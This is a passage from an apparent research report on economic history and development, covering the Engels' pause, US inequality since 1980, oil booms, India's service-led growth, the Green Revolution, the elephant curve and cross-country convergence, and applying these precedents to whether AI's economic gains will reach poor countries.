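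With the 20 per cent cut-off, the floor stayed at 13 or 14 per cent of average consumption throughout, which fits Dollar and Kraay's finding. In dollars, the floor rose by about 30 cents a day in thirty years, while the average rose by $2.53. Ravallion also compared each percentile in 1981 with the same percentile in 2011, which avoids the selection effect. The dollar gains were close to zero for the very poorest and larger further up. This comparison is the best evidence that people at the very bottom gained little.

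In an update using 2011 prices, Ravallion (2018) found that the floor had risen from $0.87 in 1981 to $1.00 in 2015. At that pace it would not reach $1.90, the poverty line then in use, until 2278. Extending the fall in the poverty rate in a straight line suggested that extreme poverty would end in 2025. That year has passed, and a tenth of humanity is still extremely poor, though this is measured against a newer line. The 2278 date is no more reliable as a forecast, since faster growth or better policy could bring it forward.

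Growth does seem to help the poorest. *Social Protection and Economic Development* (Ravallion, Jolliffe and Margitic, 2018) finds that across developing countries, higher average income goes with a higher floor, mostly directly rather than through more social spending. In 2005 prices, the floor rose from $0.55 in 1981 to $0.80 in 2008 in China, and from $0.72 in 1982 to $0.87 in 2012 in India.

Government transfers could raise the floor further, but they miss most of the people who need them. In surveys from 1998 to 2012, only about a third of the poorest fifth in the developing world received any help from safety-net programmes. Ravallion reports that the share was 53 per cent in Latin America and 20 per cent in Sub-Saharan Africa. Today's rich countries raised their floors about twice as fast after the mid-nineteenth century as developing countries did between 1981 and 2011. He thinks the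 growth of social protection in the twentieth century is a plausible reason.

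## Conditions under which the gains from growth stayed concentrated

On average, the incomes of the poor have grown in step with everyone else's, but there are well-documented exceptions. In the five episodes below, output or income rose strongly, but most of the gain went, at least for a time, to people who were not poor. Comparing each episode with a similar case in which the gains spread more widely gives some idea of what made the difference and whether the gains from AI are likely to be concentrated too.

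### Britain's early factories

Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker in Britain rose by 46 per cent, while the average real wage rose by only 12 per cent. *Engels' pause* (Allen 2009) names the period after Friedrich Engels, who wrote in 1845 that industrialists were growing rich on the misery of wage earners. By Allen's estimates, profits rose from about 20 per cent of national income in the late eighteenth century to more than 40 per cent in the middle of the nineteenth. The return on capital rose from about 10 per cent a year to over 20 per cent.

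Allen attributes the stagnation of British wages in the early nineteenth century to a shortage of capital. The new inventions needed machines and buildings, which made capital more profitable, but only people with property saved much. Between 1800 and 1830, growth in capital per worker added 0.13 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker, and the real wage did not rise. High profits gradually paid for more investment. After the middle of the century, Britain had enough capital for its new technology, and wages began to keep up with output per worker. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and the real wage by 123 per cent.

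Other historians blame the pause on bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws, which kept grain expensive until 1846. Allen's model reproduces both the pause and its end without these factors, so they aren't needed to explain it, though they may still have contributed.

Nicholas Crafts, Allen's main critic, thinks there is less to explain. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, uses newer GDP estimates, which show output per worker rising by 38 per cent between 1780 and 1840 and the buying power of earnings by 21 per cent. He also denies that workers' share of national income fell. He calculates the share from

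labour share = labour share in base year × (growth factor of wages / growth factor of output per worker).

Whether labour's share rose or fell in Britain between 1800 and 1840 depends on which prices are used to adjust wages for inflation. Output per worker grew by a factor of 1.26. Measured against the prices of everything Britain produced, wages grew by a factor of 1.34, so labour's share rose from 55.8 to 59.2 per cent. Measured against the cost of living, which shows what workers could buy, wages grew by a factor of only 1.16, which would put the share at 51.3 per cent. Crafts is right to use the first measure for labour's share, because it compares what employers paid with what they sold.

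The two measures diverged because the things Britain exported, such as cotton cloth, became much cheaper relative to the things its workers bought. The price of British exports relative to imports fell by 44 per cent between 1801 and 1840, so foreign customers received part of the gain from mechanisation. Profits rose from 17 per cent of national income in 1770 to 31 per cent in 1860, but Crafts finds that this came almost entirely at the expense of landlords.

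The wage figures are also disputed. Two other series show real earnings rising by 35 and 46.5 per cent between 1780 and 1840, which would nearly or completely eliminate the pause. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either. Most likely, living standards did lag behind output, but by less than Allen thought and without a large shift of income from labour to capital.

Some workers fared far worse than the average. Handloom weavers did well at first, when machines made yarn cheap, and their number grew from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820. Then power looms replaced them. Their weekly pay fell from 276 pence in 1805 to 75 pence in 1830, the same as in 1770. By 1850 only 43,000 weavers were left. Threshing machines also took away many farm labourers' winter earnings, which led to riots between 1830 and 1832.

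Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, use the weavers to argue that higher productivity doesn't automatically raise wages. For wages to rise, automation has to come with new tasks for workers or enough extra hiring in other industries. They add that wages are unlikely to rise if workers cannot press for a share of the gains. Britain did eventually create new kinds of work. The share of families in lower-middle-class occupations rose from 9 to 15 per cent between 1798 and 1846.

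Another weakness of the comparison with AI is that early industrial technology spread slowly. Steam power added only about 0.02 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1800 and 1830, and its largest effect came nearly a century after James Watt's patent. Crafts concludes that anyone looking for a case of rapid automation seriously reducing labour's share of income "must look elsewhere".

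### The United States since 1980

Economists agree that income reported on American tax returns has become much more concentrated, but they disagree about who receives the rest of national income. That remainder, about 40 per cent of the total, doesn't appear on those returns, so economists have to assign it to people by assumption.

Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman find that the richest 1 per cent of Americans received 9 per cent of income after taxes and transfers in 1960 and 15 per cent in 2019. Gerald Auten and David Splinter find that the share rose only from 8 to 9 per cent, according to Gale, Sabelhaus and Thorpe in *Measuring Income Inequality*. Piketty and his co-authors also find almost no growth in the bottom half's average real income before tax between 1979 and 2019, but Auten and Splinter (2024), in *Income Inequality in the United States*, put the rise at more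 than a third before tax and two-thirds after tax.

Piketty, Saez and Zucman (2026), in *Income Inequality in the United States*, a reply of the same title, trace three-quarters of the disagreement over the top 1 per cent to eight kinds of income. Adding a missing kind of income changes the top group's share as follows:

new top share = (1 − q) × old top share + q × t,

where q is the added income as a fraction of the new total and t is the fraction of it that goes to the top group. The largest item before tax is profit that business partnerships can legally leave untaxed because of generous depreciation rules. It came to 2.2 per cent of national income in 2019. Piketty and colleagues assign 65 per cent of it to the top 1 per cent, and Auten and Splinter assign 11 per cent. The difference in the top share is therefore (0.65 − 0.11) × 2.2, or about 1.2 percentage points.

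Piketty and colleagues have the better argument on untaxed profit. This profit belongs to partnerships, whose owners are mostly rich, but Auten and Splinter's method assigns most of it to sole proprietors, a group that includes ride-share drivers. Auten and Splinter also divide half of government spending on things such as defence and education equally among everyone, which raises the measured incomes of the poor by an amount they cannot spend on food or rent.

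For top incomes, the Congressional Budget Office's estimates fall between the two. The top 1 per cent's share of income before transfers and taxes doubled from 9 per cent in 1979 to 18 per cent in 2022, while the poorest fifth's share fell from 5 to 4 per cent, according to Fortune (2026). The Tax Foundation reports from the same data that average income after transfers and taxes has doubled since 1979 for the poorest fifth, and has grown by about 65 per cent for the middle three-fifths and 144 per cent for the richest fifth.

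Congressional Budget Office (CBO) figures show that poor Americans' incomes rose, but more slowly than those of the rich, and that much of the increase came through the government. Transfers grew from 5 per cent of national income in 1960 to 16 per cent in 2019, according to Auten and Splinter. Gains that depend on government support can disappear quickly. In 2022, as pandemic support was running out, income before transfers and taxes rose for every group except the richest fifth, but income after transfers and taxes fell for every group, according to the CBO's *The Distribution of Household Income, 2022* (2026).

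Automation is one cause of the weak wage growth. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative holds that automation since 1980 has lowered the real wages of the workers it affected. Economists also point to weaker unions, import competition and lower top tax rates, but have not settled how much each contributed. New technology alone cannot explain the pattern, because the decades before 1980 also brought plenty of it. In their original 2018 study, Piketty, Saez and Zucman found that the bottom half's pre-tax income roughly doubled between 1946 and 1980, growing slightly faster than the national average. The gains have since stayed concentrated for more than 40 years, and this period has not clearly ended.

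### Oil in Equatorial Guinea, Angola and Nigeria

Equatorial Guinea was one of Africa's poorest countries when companies found large offshore oil fields there in the mid-1990s. By 2008 its GDP per person was roughly $20,000, more than Poland's. Yet a national household survey in 2006 found that about 77 per cent of the population was poor by the country's own standard.

Oil can keep the gains from growth concentrated because it needs few local workers. Foreign companies bring the equipment and most of the skilled staff, and the income arrives as payments to the government. Whoever controls the government then decides who benefits. In 2017 a French court convicted Equatorial Guinea's vice-president, who is the president's son, of laundering embezzled public money. In Angola, the IMF found in 2011 that $32 billion of government funds from the previous four years was unaccounted for. Investigators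 later traced most of it to off-budget spending by the state oil company, so not all of it was stolen, but neither parliament nor the public had any say in how it was spent.

An oil boom can also make poor people worse off. Oil exports raise the value of a country's currency, which makes imported food cheaper and the country's own crops harder to sell abroad. Economists call this Dutch disease. Nigeria's exports of groundnuts and palm oil collapsed during its 1970s boom. Xavier Sala-i-Martin and Arvind Subramanian estimated in 2003 that Nigeria's income per person was about the same in 2000 as in 1970, while the share of people living on less than $1 a day had risen from 36 to about 70 per cent. Nigerian surveys from those years are low in quality, so the exact figures are unreliable, but three decades of oil revenue clearly did not bring broad prosperity.

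Indonesia had oil too, and in the 1970s it was about as poor as Nigeria. Its government spent much of the money on things that poor rural people needed. It built more than 61,000 primary schools between 1973 and 1979, subsidised fertiliser and improved rural roads. It also devalued the currency several times, which protected farmers who sold abroad. The official poverty rate fell from 40 per cent in 1976 to 11 per cent in 1996. President Suharto's government was authoritarian and notoriously corrupt, so oil money can reach the poor without clean government, provided the government has some reason to spend on them. Suharto had seen rural unrest and rice shortages bring down his predecessor.

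Oil booms usually end when prices fall or the oil runs out. Equatorial Guinea's economy has shrunk in most years since the early 2010s, and most of its people gained little from the boom.

### Services in India

Between 1987 and 2011 India's income per person tripled, and workers leaving farming went into services and construction instead of factories. *Growing Like India* (Fan, Peters and Zilibotti, 2021) examines who gained from this pattern, concentrating on consumer services such as shops, restaurants and local transport. These services employ far more people than India's software industry, and information technology accounted for less than 1 per cent of Indian jobs in 2011.

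Official statistics measure productivity in these services badly, partly because it is hard to tell a better restaurant from a more expensive one. Fan and colleagues instead infer it from a model of about 400 districts, using surveys of what people bought and where they worked. In the model, a district has more productive services if it employs more people in them than its residents' incomes would predict. They then set productivity in one sector back to its 1987 level in every district, let prices and wages adjust, and calculate what share of their 2011 income people would give up to avoid the change.

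| Share of 2011 income people would give up to keep productivity growth in | Least urban fifth of districts | Most urban fifth of districts |
|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 21% | 14% |
| Consumer services | not reported separately here | 41% |

The gains from services were smaller outside the big cities and rose steeply with income. Some very rich households in Bangalore would give up close to 70 per cent of their income to keep those gains. In Bankura, a rural district of West Bengal, very poor households gained little from services but would give up 30 per cent of their income to keep the growth in farm productivity.

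The difference comes from what people buy and where it is produced. A family in Bankura spends most of its money on food and cannot eat at restaurants in Bangalore, so it gains nothing when those restaurants improve. Food can be transported, so higher farm productivity anywhere in India lowers the price the family pays.

These estimates come from a model and depend on its assumptions about what people buy as they grow richer. Fan and colleagues get similar results when they allow for migration, foreign trade and differences in skill. They also find that for the bottom three-quarters of Indians, agriculture, industry and consumer services contributed about equally to the gains. Service-led growth therefore favoured the urban rich, but others also gained from it.

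Extreme poverty in India nevertheless fell steeply. By the World Bank's figures, it fell from about half the population in 1987 to a little over a fifth in 2011, on the $1.90-a-day line then in use. On the present $3.00 line, it fell from 27 per cent in 2011–12 to 5 per cent in 2022–23, though a change in survey methods accounts for part of that drop. India's growth was unequal but still reached the poor, helped by rising farm productivity, construction jobs and government programmes such as subsidised grain.

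Vietnam's growth involved its poor more directly. In the late 1980s it divided collective farmland fairly equally among households, which then grew rice for export. Clothing and shoe factories later hired many of these households' children. Vietnam's official poverty rate fell from 58 per cent in 1993 to about 20 per cent in 2004, while India's fell from 45 to 37 per cent over nearly the same years. The two countries draw their poverty lines differently and Vietnam's economy grew faster, so the type of growth explains only part of the contrast.

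### The Green Revolution

In the 1960s, publicly funded research centres in the Philippines and Mexico began releasing rice and wheat varieties that yielded much more grain. Early observers feared that rich farmers would take most of the gain, because the new seeds did best with irrigation and fertiliser. Donald Freebairn reviewed more than 300 studies in 1995. Of those that reached a conclusion, about four-fifths reported that inequality had risen between farms or between regions. General essays and studies by authors from rich countries were more likely to report this. Case studies in India and the Philippines, which looked at farmers more closely, more often found no increase.

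Later work has focused on how large the gains were. *Two Blades of Grass* (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021) uses the fact that improved varieties of different crops became available at different times. It compares the yields of crops that had improved varieties with the yields of crops that did not yet have them, across 90 developing countries. It then combines the estimated yield effects with the mix of crops each country grew beforehand to predict each country's gain, and tests whether countries with larger predicted gains grew faster.

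"Two Blades of Grass" estimates that the Green Revolution's new crop varieties raised food crop yields by 44 per cent between 1965 and 2010. Introducing them ten years later would have lowered GDP per person in 2010 by 17 per cent, or $1,273, across the developing countries in the sample. In today's least developed countries, the loss would have been $392. The smaller figure partly reflects lower incomes, but it also fits the uneven spread of the seeds. Rice and wheat improved most, while cassava and sorghum, which many poor Africans grow, got new varieties later and gained less from them.

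These estimates of average gains don't contradict the reviews that found rising inequality. The new seeds could even hurt farmers whose own yields haven't changed, because bigger harvests elsewhere push down the price of grain. Poor people who buy most of their food gain from the lower price. Gollin and colleagues measure national income, so their study cannot show whether the poorest gained or lost overall.

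The seeds spread widely because no company controlled them. Gollin and colleagues point out that they were in the public domain and reproduced themselves, so farmers could sell or give them to neighbours. *Technology and Economic Development* (Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson, 2026) reviews early research on the Indian varieties, which found that farmers adopted the new seeds slowly at first because they knew little about them, then learned from experience and from each other. Schooling also paid more where the new seeds arrived, which favoured families who could already afford it.

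In North Arcot, a rice-growing district in southern India, Peter Hazell and C. Ramasamy found that over about a decade from 1973, small farmers' real incomes rose by roughly 90 per cent and landless labourers' by 125 per cent. Higher yields created more work at harvest, so the labourers gained through wages.

Taiwan reformed land ownership before most of its growth began. In 1949 the government capped farm rents at 37.5 per cent of the main crop, and in 1953 it bought land from landlords and resold it to their tenants. The share of farm families who owned all the land they worked rose from about a third to about three-fifths. When yields improved, most of the gain went to the people doing the farming. Taiwan's Gini coefficient fell from 0.32 in 1964 to 0.28 by 1980 despite very rapid growth. Land reform contributed to this fall, as did heavy investment in schools and the large number of factory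 jobs.

### Five conditions, applied to AI

Labour-saving technology did the most harm to people who could not find other work, such as the handloom weavers. The new rice varieties, by contrast, needed more labour, and landless people gained from them. Concentrated ownership mattered most when production needed few workers. A cotton mill had to hire people even if it had few owners, but an oil field could greatly raise a country's average income while employing hardly anyone.

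Poor people can gain from growth in an industry they don't work in if they buy what it makes, as poor households elsewhere did when Indian farming grew. They gain little if the industry serves richer customers nearby. Even a free technology is of limited use to people who lack the other things needed to use it, which for the new seeds were water, fertiliser and the credit to buy the fertiliser. Government spending could make up for much of the disadvantage, as it did in Indonesia and the United States.

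These episodes are famous because the gains from growth stayed concentrated, so we cannot tell from them how often the same conditions lead to the same result. Large cross-country comparisons have found few reliable predictors of whether the poor's share of income rises or falls. The conditions are reasons to expect concentrated gains, but they do not reliably predict them.

AI resembles oil in that the most advanced models and chips belong to a few owners and need few workers. Equatorial Guinea could at least have taxed the oil companies on its own territory, but Malawi has no such power over a chip maker in Taiwan. AI also resembles the new seeds, because many capable models are free to copy and adapt, but unlike the seeds, they need electricity. The table applies each condition to a typical low-income country, using figures from earlier sections where they exist.

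| Condition | Does AI meet it? | What is known | What is a guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| The technology saves labour where labour is plentiful | Mostly not yet | AI does office work far better than farm work, and few people in poor countries have office jobs | When robots will become cheaper than very low-paid workers |
| Few people own the key asset | Yes for advanced models and chips, less so for basic models | Poor countries own very little AI capital, but anyone can download many models | Whether competition will keep prices low and limit owners' profits |
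| Growth happens where the poor neither work nor sell | Mostly yes | About six in ten extremely poor workers are in agriculture, while AI income starts mainly in American and Chinese technology firms | Whether AI advice will raise harvests, or richer customers will buy more from poor farmers |
| The poor lack the complements | Yes | Less than half the population has electricity and about a quarter has internet access | How much voice services on basic phones can do without them |
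| The state does not tax the gains and spend them on the poor | Yes at present | In surveys from 1998 to 2012, safety nets reached a fifth of the poorest fifth in Sub-Saharan Africa, and AI's main owners are abroad | Whether governments will collect more tax, or rich countries will share AI income |

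## Whether growth has spread from rich countries to poor ones

A country can share its growth widely and still leave its people poor if it grows little. For most of the past two centuries, poor countries grew more slowly than rich ones. From about the 1990s, many poor countries, especially in Asia, grew faster than rich ones, but in the past decade much of Africa has fallen further behind.

When poorer countries grow faster than richer ones, the ratio of rich to poor incomes shrinks, which economists call convergence. This can happen because poor countries speed up or because rich countries slow down, so convergence alone doesn't show that growth in rich countries caused growth in poor ones.

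### The elephant curve

Lakner and Milanovic (2015), in *Global Income Distribution*, drew a growth incidence curve for the whole world from 1988 to 2008. No single survey covers the whole world, so they combined 565 national household surveys from around 1988, 1993, 1998, 2003 and 2008. They divided each country's people into ten equal groups, from poorest to richest, and assigned everyone in a group that group's average income. They then adjusted for inflation and for price differences between countries, and ranked the groups from all countries together. Some surveys record income and others record spending, which is usually distributed more equally, so they used the same type of survey for each country throughout.

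| Position in the world | Income per year, 1988 | Income per year, 2008 | Growth | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest 10% | $201 | $251 | 25% | $50 |
| 50th to 60th percentile | $791 | $1,359 | 72% | $568 |
| 80th to 90th percentile | $7,414 | $7,754 | 5% | $340 |
| 95th to 99th percentile | $21,161 | $26,844 | 27% | $5,683 |
| Richest 1% | $38,964 | $64,213 | 65% | $25,249 |
| World average | $3,295 | $4,097 | 24% | $802 |

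On a graph, income growth is high around the middle of the distribution, falls almost to zero around the 80th percentile and rises sharply at the very top. Commentators compared this shape to an elephant with a raised trunk. The people in the middle were mostly Asian, and the richest 1 per cent came overwhelmingly from rich countries. Many readers took the dip to show that globalisation had left the lower middle class of the rich world with nothing. The curve looks quite different when growth is measured in dollars, because the richest 5 per cent received 44 per cent of all the extra income.

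The curve is least reliable for the poorest people. The 1988 surveys covered only 28.5 per cent of Sub-Saharan Africa's population, against 74 per cent in 2008, and four African countries had data for both years. Chinese people made up almost 40 per cent of the world's poorest twentieth in 1988 but none of it in 2008, when Africans and Indians had taken their place. The left end of the curve therefore compares many poor Chinese villagers in 1988 with poor people in other countries in 2008.

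### What the critics corrected

Adam Corlett of the Resolution Foundation, a British think tank, reworked the same data in *Examining an elephant* (2016) and found that the list of countries had changed between 1988 and 2008. The countries added were mostly poorer than average. With the same countries in both years, average income grew by 32 per cent instead of 24 per cent. The original data also seemed to show the poorest 1 per cent losing 45 per cent of their income. Much of that loss came from adding the Democratic Republic of Congo, the poorest country in the 2008 data, which had no figures for 1988.

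Population growth also pulled the averages down. Suppose one person lives on $10 a day in a rich country and another on $2 in a poor one. If the poor country gains a second person living on $2, average income falls from $6 to $4.67, although nobody's income has fallen. Corlett calculated that changes in population alone would have lowered income at the world's 75th percentile by about a quarter. When he kept each country's population at its 1988 level, world average income grew by 41 per cent, and every percentile except the lowest gained at least 26 per cent.

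Much of the dip came from Japan and from countries that had been in the Soviet bloc. Incomes in Eastern Europe collapsed after 1988, while Japan's figures showed an implausible fall of 24 per cent between 2002 and 2008, probably because researchers had joined two surveys that weren't comparable. In the other rich countries, average income grew by 52 per cent, though the poorest 60 per cent of Americans did worse than most, gaining only 20 to 30 per cent. When Corlett removed China as well, growth became remarkably even across the world, so China accounted for most of the elephant's high back.

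Surveys also miss many of the richest people. As a rough test, Lakner and Milanovic took the gap between each country's household survey and its national accounts and assigned all of it to the richest tenth. This raised the world's Gini coefficient by 0.04 to 0.06 and eliminated nearly all of its decline. They regard this as an extreme upper bound. *The elephant curve* (American Economic Association, 2019) summarises a later study with tax data, which found that the richest 1 per cent received more than twice as much of the world's income growth as the poorest half. Missing top incomes weaken the claim that the world became more equal, but people lower down still gained.

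The elephant curve ranks people by income separately in each year, so it compares different people in the two years. Lakner and Milanovic therefore drew a second version that follows the same tenth of each country's population over time, even if its world rank changes. This version covers 63 countries and has nearly the same shape, with the fastest growth around the 40th percentile and the slowest around the 85th, but the poorest groups did better than in the original. Starting in 1993 let the economists include 16 African countries instead of four, and in that version the incomes of some of the very poorest groups grew fast. The Asian boom was therefore real, and the evidence that growth bypassed the world's poorest people is weaker than the original curve suggests.

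### After 2008

Between 2008 and 2018, the global curve of income growth lost its elephant shape. It sloped downward, with the incomes of the world's poorest fifth growing by around 7 per cent a year and those of the richest 1 per cent by 1.3 per cent, according to *The three eras of global inequality, 1820–2020* (Milanovic, 2024). The slow growth at the top was largely due to the financial crisis, which hit rich people in rich countries.

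Milanovic calls the improvement at the bottom "somewhat illusory". The average income of the world's poorest fifth rose partly because the people who joined the group had never been quite as poor as those they replaced. About 200 million rural Chinese were in the poorest fifth in 2008, but only 75 million were by 2018. Better-off people from countries that had grown more slowly took their places, including 76 million Bangladeshis and 56 million Pakistanis. The number of Nigerians in the group rose from a little over 20 million to almost 70 million.

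But his figures also show real gains, and the reshuffling explains only part of the improvement. The average income of the groups that made up the poorest fifth in 2008 rose from $408 a year then to $727 in 2018, whatever their rank by that time. Among these groups, average income rose from $430 to $987 in Ethiopia and from $406 to $701 in Tanzania.

Global inequality has fallen since the 1990s on most measures, though estimates of its level depend on the price data used. *Global Inequality and Economic Growth*, a World Bank paper (Garcia Rojas, Yonzan and Lakner, 2025), puts the world's Gini coefficient at 0.70 in 1990 and 0.62 in 2019. The coefficient rose during the pandemic, then fell to 0.614 in 2024. The newest figures are based partly on projections of national growth, so they would miss any recent change in inequality within countries.

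The ratio of the richest tenth's spending to that of the poorest half also fell, from about 20 in 2020 to 18 in 2025, according to Brookings' *The present and future of global inequality*. But a person in North America or Oceania still earns about 13 times as much on average as one in Sub-Saharan Africa, according to People's Archive of Rural India's *World Inequality Report 2026*, a summary of the World Inequality Lab's latest report.

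Income gaps have widened in dollars. Milanovic finds that the average difference in income between two randomly chosen people grew by 47 per cent between 1988 and 2018, while average income grew by 70 per cent.

### How much of this was China

To separate countries' contributions, economists use a measure of inequality called the mean log deviation. For each person, it takes the logarithm of the world's average income divided by that person's income, and then averages the results. Unlike the Gini coefficient, it splits exactly into inequality within countries and inequality between their averages. The part between countries is

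B = ln(μ) − Σ s_c × ln(μ_c),

where μ is the world's average income, μ_c is average income in country c, and s_c is that country's share of the world's population. Garcia Rojas and colleagues find that the part within countries hardly moved, from 0.244 in 1990 to 0.243 in 2019. Nearly all of the fall in global inequality therefore came from the averages of poor countries catching up.

In Lakner and Milanovic's data, B fell from 0.95 in 1988 to 0.79 in 2008. Over the same period, average income rose by 229 per cent in China and by 24 per cent in the world. If Chinese incomes had risen by only 24 per cent and everyone else's had grown as they did, B would still have been about 0.95 in 2008, so China accounts for practically all of the convergence.

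India contributed little before 2008 because its average income grew by 34 per cent, not much faster than the world's. Its large falls in poverty came later. Sub-Saharan Africa started ahead of India and China, but its average income barely grew, from $742 a year in 1993 to $762 in 2008. Over the same period, average income rose from $572 to $1,592 in China and from $560 to $723 in India.

China's growth can no longer reduce global inequality much. If average income in country c grows by 1 per cent, B changes by approximately

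s_c × (μ_c/μ − 1) / 100.

Growth in a country reduces inequality between countries while that country is poorer than the world average and increases it once the country is richer. China's average income rose from 15 per cent of the world's in 1988 to about 92 per cent in 2018, so 1 per cent of growth there reduced inequality between countries about a tenth as much in 2018 as in 1988. India's average income was still 18 per cent of the world's in 2008, so its growth can keep reducing inequality between countries for some time, but India, like China, has few extremely poor people left.

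The World Bank also shows much less progress against extreme poverty when China and India are excluded. Most people who remain extremely poor live in African countries that have not yet had a boom comparable to China's or India's.

Garcia Rojas and colleagues projected what would happen if every country repeated its average growth of 2010 to 2019. The world's Gini coefficient would fall slightly for about a decade, then rise to 0.606 in 2050, close to its 2024 level. In their most optimistic scenario, poor countries grow faster, inequality within countries falls, and the coefficient drops to 0.559. In their worst scenario, it reaches 0.625. None of these scenarios includes a separate boost from AI.

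### Two centuries of divergence

Coefficient Giving estimates that income in Britain was about 5 times that in Mali in 1800 and is about 25 times as high today. Britain needed to grow only about 0.7 percentage points a year faster than Mali to widen the gap this much, because the difference compounded for more than two centuries. Mali also gained from industrial technology, but later and less.

Between 1820 and 1990, income per person grew more than elevenfold in Western Europe but little more than doubled in Sub-Saharan Africa, so the ratio between the two regions grew about fivefold, much like the ratio between Britain and Mali. Milanovic estimates that the world's Gini coefficient rose from 0.50 in 1820 to 0.62 just before the First World War, and stayed between 0.67 and 0.70 in the second half of the twentieth century. The nineteenth-century figures are rough because they rest on reconstructed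 national incomes and very little information about how income was distributed.

New technology and colonial conquest both contributed to the divergence. In the same period, European states conquered most of Africa and colonised India, and Japan colonised Korea and Taiwan. Because industrialisation and conquest happened together, it is hard to say how far Africa would have fallen behind from late adoption of the technology alone.

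Some economists think a gap between rich and poor countries can last indefinitely while both grow at the same rate. In a model by Acemoglu and colleagues, countries far behind the technological frontier improve quickly because they can copy what others have invented. Their growth slows as they get closer, because copying gets harder, and speeds up again if they fall further behind, so every country eventually grows at the frontier's rate. A country's schools, institutions and credit markets determine how far behind it stays.

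An older and simpler model, which Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps published in 1966, shows what happens when the frontier speeds up. Let F be the frontier's level of technology, A the poor country's level, g the frontier's growth rate and λ the speed at which the poor country copies. The poor country's technology grows at the rate λ × (F/A − 1). In the long run this has to equal g, which gives

F/A = 1 + g/λ.

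If the frontier grows at 2 per cent a year and a poor country adopts 0.5 per cent of the technology it lacks each year (λ), the frontier's technology will in the long run be five times as advanced as the poor country's. If frontier growth doubles to 4 per cent, the poor country eventually grows at 4 per cent too, but the ratio rises to nine. The poor country would have to copy twice as fast to keep it at five. By this reasoning, an AI boom could raise growth everywhere and still leave poor countries permanently further behind, unless AI also made technology easier to copy.

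### Catch-up since the 1990s

China's size gives it great influence over global inequality, so most tests of convergence count every country equally. Economists compare growth with starting income using the equation

growth = a + b × ln(starting income).

A negative b means that poorer countries grew faster. *Converging to Convergence* (Michael Kremer, Jack Willis and Yang You, 2021) found that b fell from about 0.5 between 1985 and 1995, when richer countries were pulling ahead, to about −0.7 between 2005 and 2015. At −0.7, a country with a tenth of another's income grows about 1.6 percentage points a year faster. Even so, shrinking a tenfold income gap to a threefold one would take about a century.

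Economists disagree about why this happened. Kremer and his co-authors point to both faster growth in poor countries and slower growth in rich ones. They also note that poor countries' policies and institutions had become more like those of rich countries. In *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence* (2021), Dev Patel, Justin Sandefur and Arvind Subramanian attribute the change mainly to faster and steadier growth in the developing world. High commodity prices probably helped too, as China's boom raised demand for the oil and metals that many African countries export.

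Daron Acemoglu and Carlos Molina objected that the trend towards convergence disappears once the equation allows for lasting differences between countries. In that case, each country may be approaching its own level of income rather than that of the United States. Poor countries still grew faster for a time, but the objection gives less reason to expect them to keep catching up.

If poor countries caught up because they improved their own economies, they might keep catching up. But if they caught up partly because rich countries slowed down, an AI boom in rich countries would make further catching up harder.

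### The recent stall

The poorest countries began to fall further behind rich ones again in the mid-2010s. Between 2016 and 2024, income per person rose in the United States and fell slightly in Sub-Saharan Africa, so the ratio of the first to the second grew by about 19 per cent. Milanovic finds that differences between countries' average incomes, weighted by population, stopped shrinking after 2018.

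The pandemic then caused the largest rise in global inequality since at least 1990. According to Garcia Rojas and colleagues, inequality between countries grew by 4.9 per cent in 2020, because incomes fell more in many poorer countries than in rich ones. Inequality within countries fell slightly, partly because of emergency payments to poor households in richer countries, and this offset some of the increase.

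In June 2026, the World Bank did not forecast a quick recovery. Axios' *Poorest countries aren't set up to benefit from AI productivity* reports that the Bank expects the world economy to grow by 2.5 per cent in 2026, down from 2.9 per cent in 2025, partly because of the war in Iran. The Bank expects developing economies to grow by 3.6 per cent, but China and India dominate that figure. In many of the poorest countries, the population grows by 2.5 per cent a year, so even 3.6 per cent growth would raise income per person by only about 1.1 per cent, which is slower than recent growth in the United States.

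Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, wrote that the 2020s may already be a lost decade for development. The Bank still thinks that AI, clean energy and regional trade could make the 2030s the most prosperous decade since the 1970s. But poor countries will enter the 2030s with heavy debts and after years of little investment. The 24 poorest economies have less than 0.1 per cent of the world's data-centre capacity.

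The world's Gini coefficient is still falling despite the stall. India and other large Asian countries can grow fast enough to make the world as a whole more equal while much of Africa falls behind. The African trend matters more for the poorest people.

### Which precedent fits AI

The Industrial Revolution is the clearest case of a new technology speeding up growth in the leading countries, and poor countries did not keep pace. People who expect poor countries to gain late from AI and fall behind cite this precedent. But many people in Mali can now reach an AI model by phone, whereas a Malian farmer in 1850 could not use a British steam engine. Poor countries have also adopted newer technologies with shorter delays, and most now govern themselves.

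The hopeful view draws on Asia's catch-up. China showed that a very large, very poor country can raise incomes at almost every level within a generation, mostly by using technology invented elsewhere. It also invested heavily and had a capable state and hundreds of millions of workers ready to move into factories. The World Bank's advice to adapt existing AI tools also starts with copying, but phone services change an economy much less than industrialisation does.

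China's rise is also the main precedent for the most pessimistic view. If poor countries catch up by selling goods made with cheap labour, and AI makes that labour less valuable, later countries could lose the chance to grow as China did. China's experience cannot show whether they will find another route, because no large country has yet had to grow rich in a world where machines do most factory work.

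The convergence of the 1990s and 2000s is better evidence in one respect, because it involved many countries rather than one. But it lasted only about two decades, during which growth in rich countries was slowing and commodity prices were high for several years. It therefore shows that poor countries can catch up when rich countries are growing slowly. A large AI boom would speed up growth in rich countries, and this period provides no evidence that poor countries can keep up with a sudden acceleration.

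## How long new technologies take to reach poor countries, and whether AI is faster

Over the past two centuries, the delay before a new technology arrives in poor countries has shrunk from decades to a few years. After it arrives, though, people and firms there use it much less than those in rich countries, and this gap in use has widened. AI chatbots spread to many middle-income countries within months of their release, but use in the poorest countries was still very low in 2025. Very little evidence covers AI on farms and in factories.

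### Dating a technology's arrival

Records rarely show when a country got its first tractor or telephone line, so economists infer the date from how use grew afterwards. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) did this for 15 technologies in 166 countries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. Differences in adoption accounted for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries.

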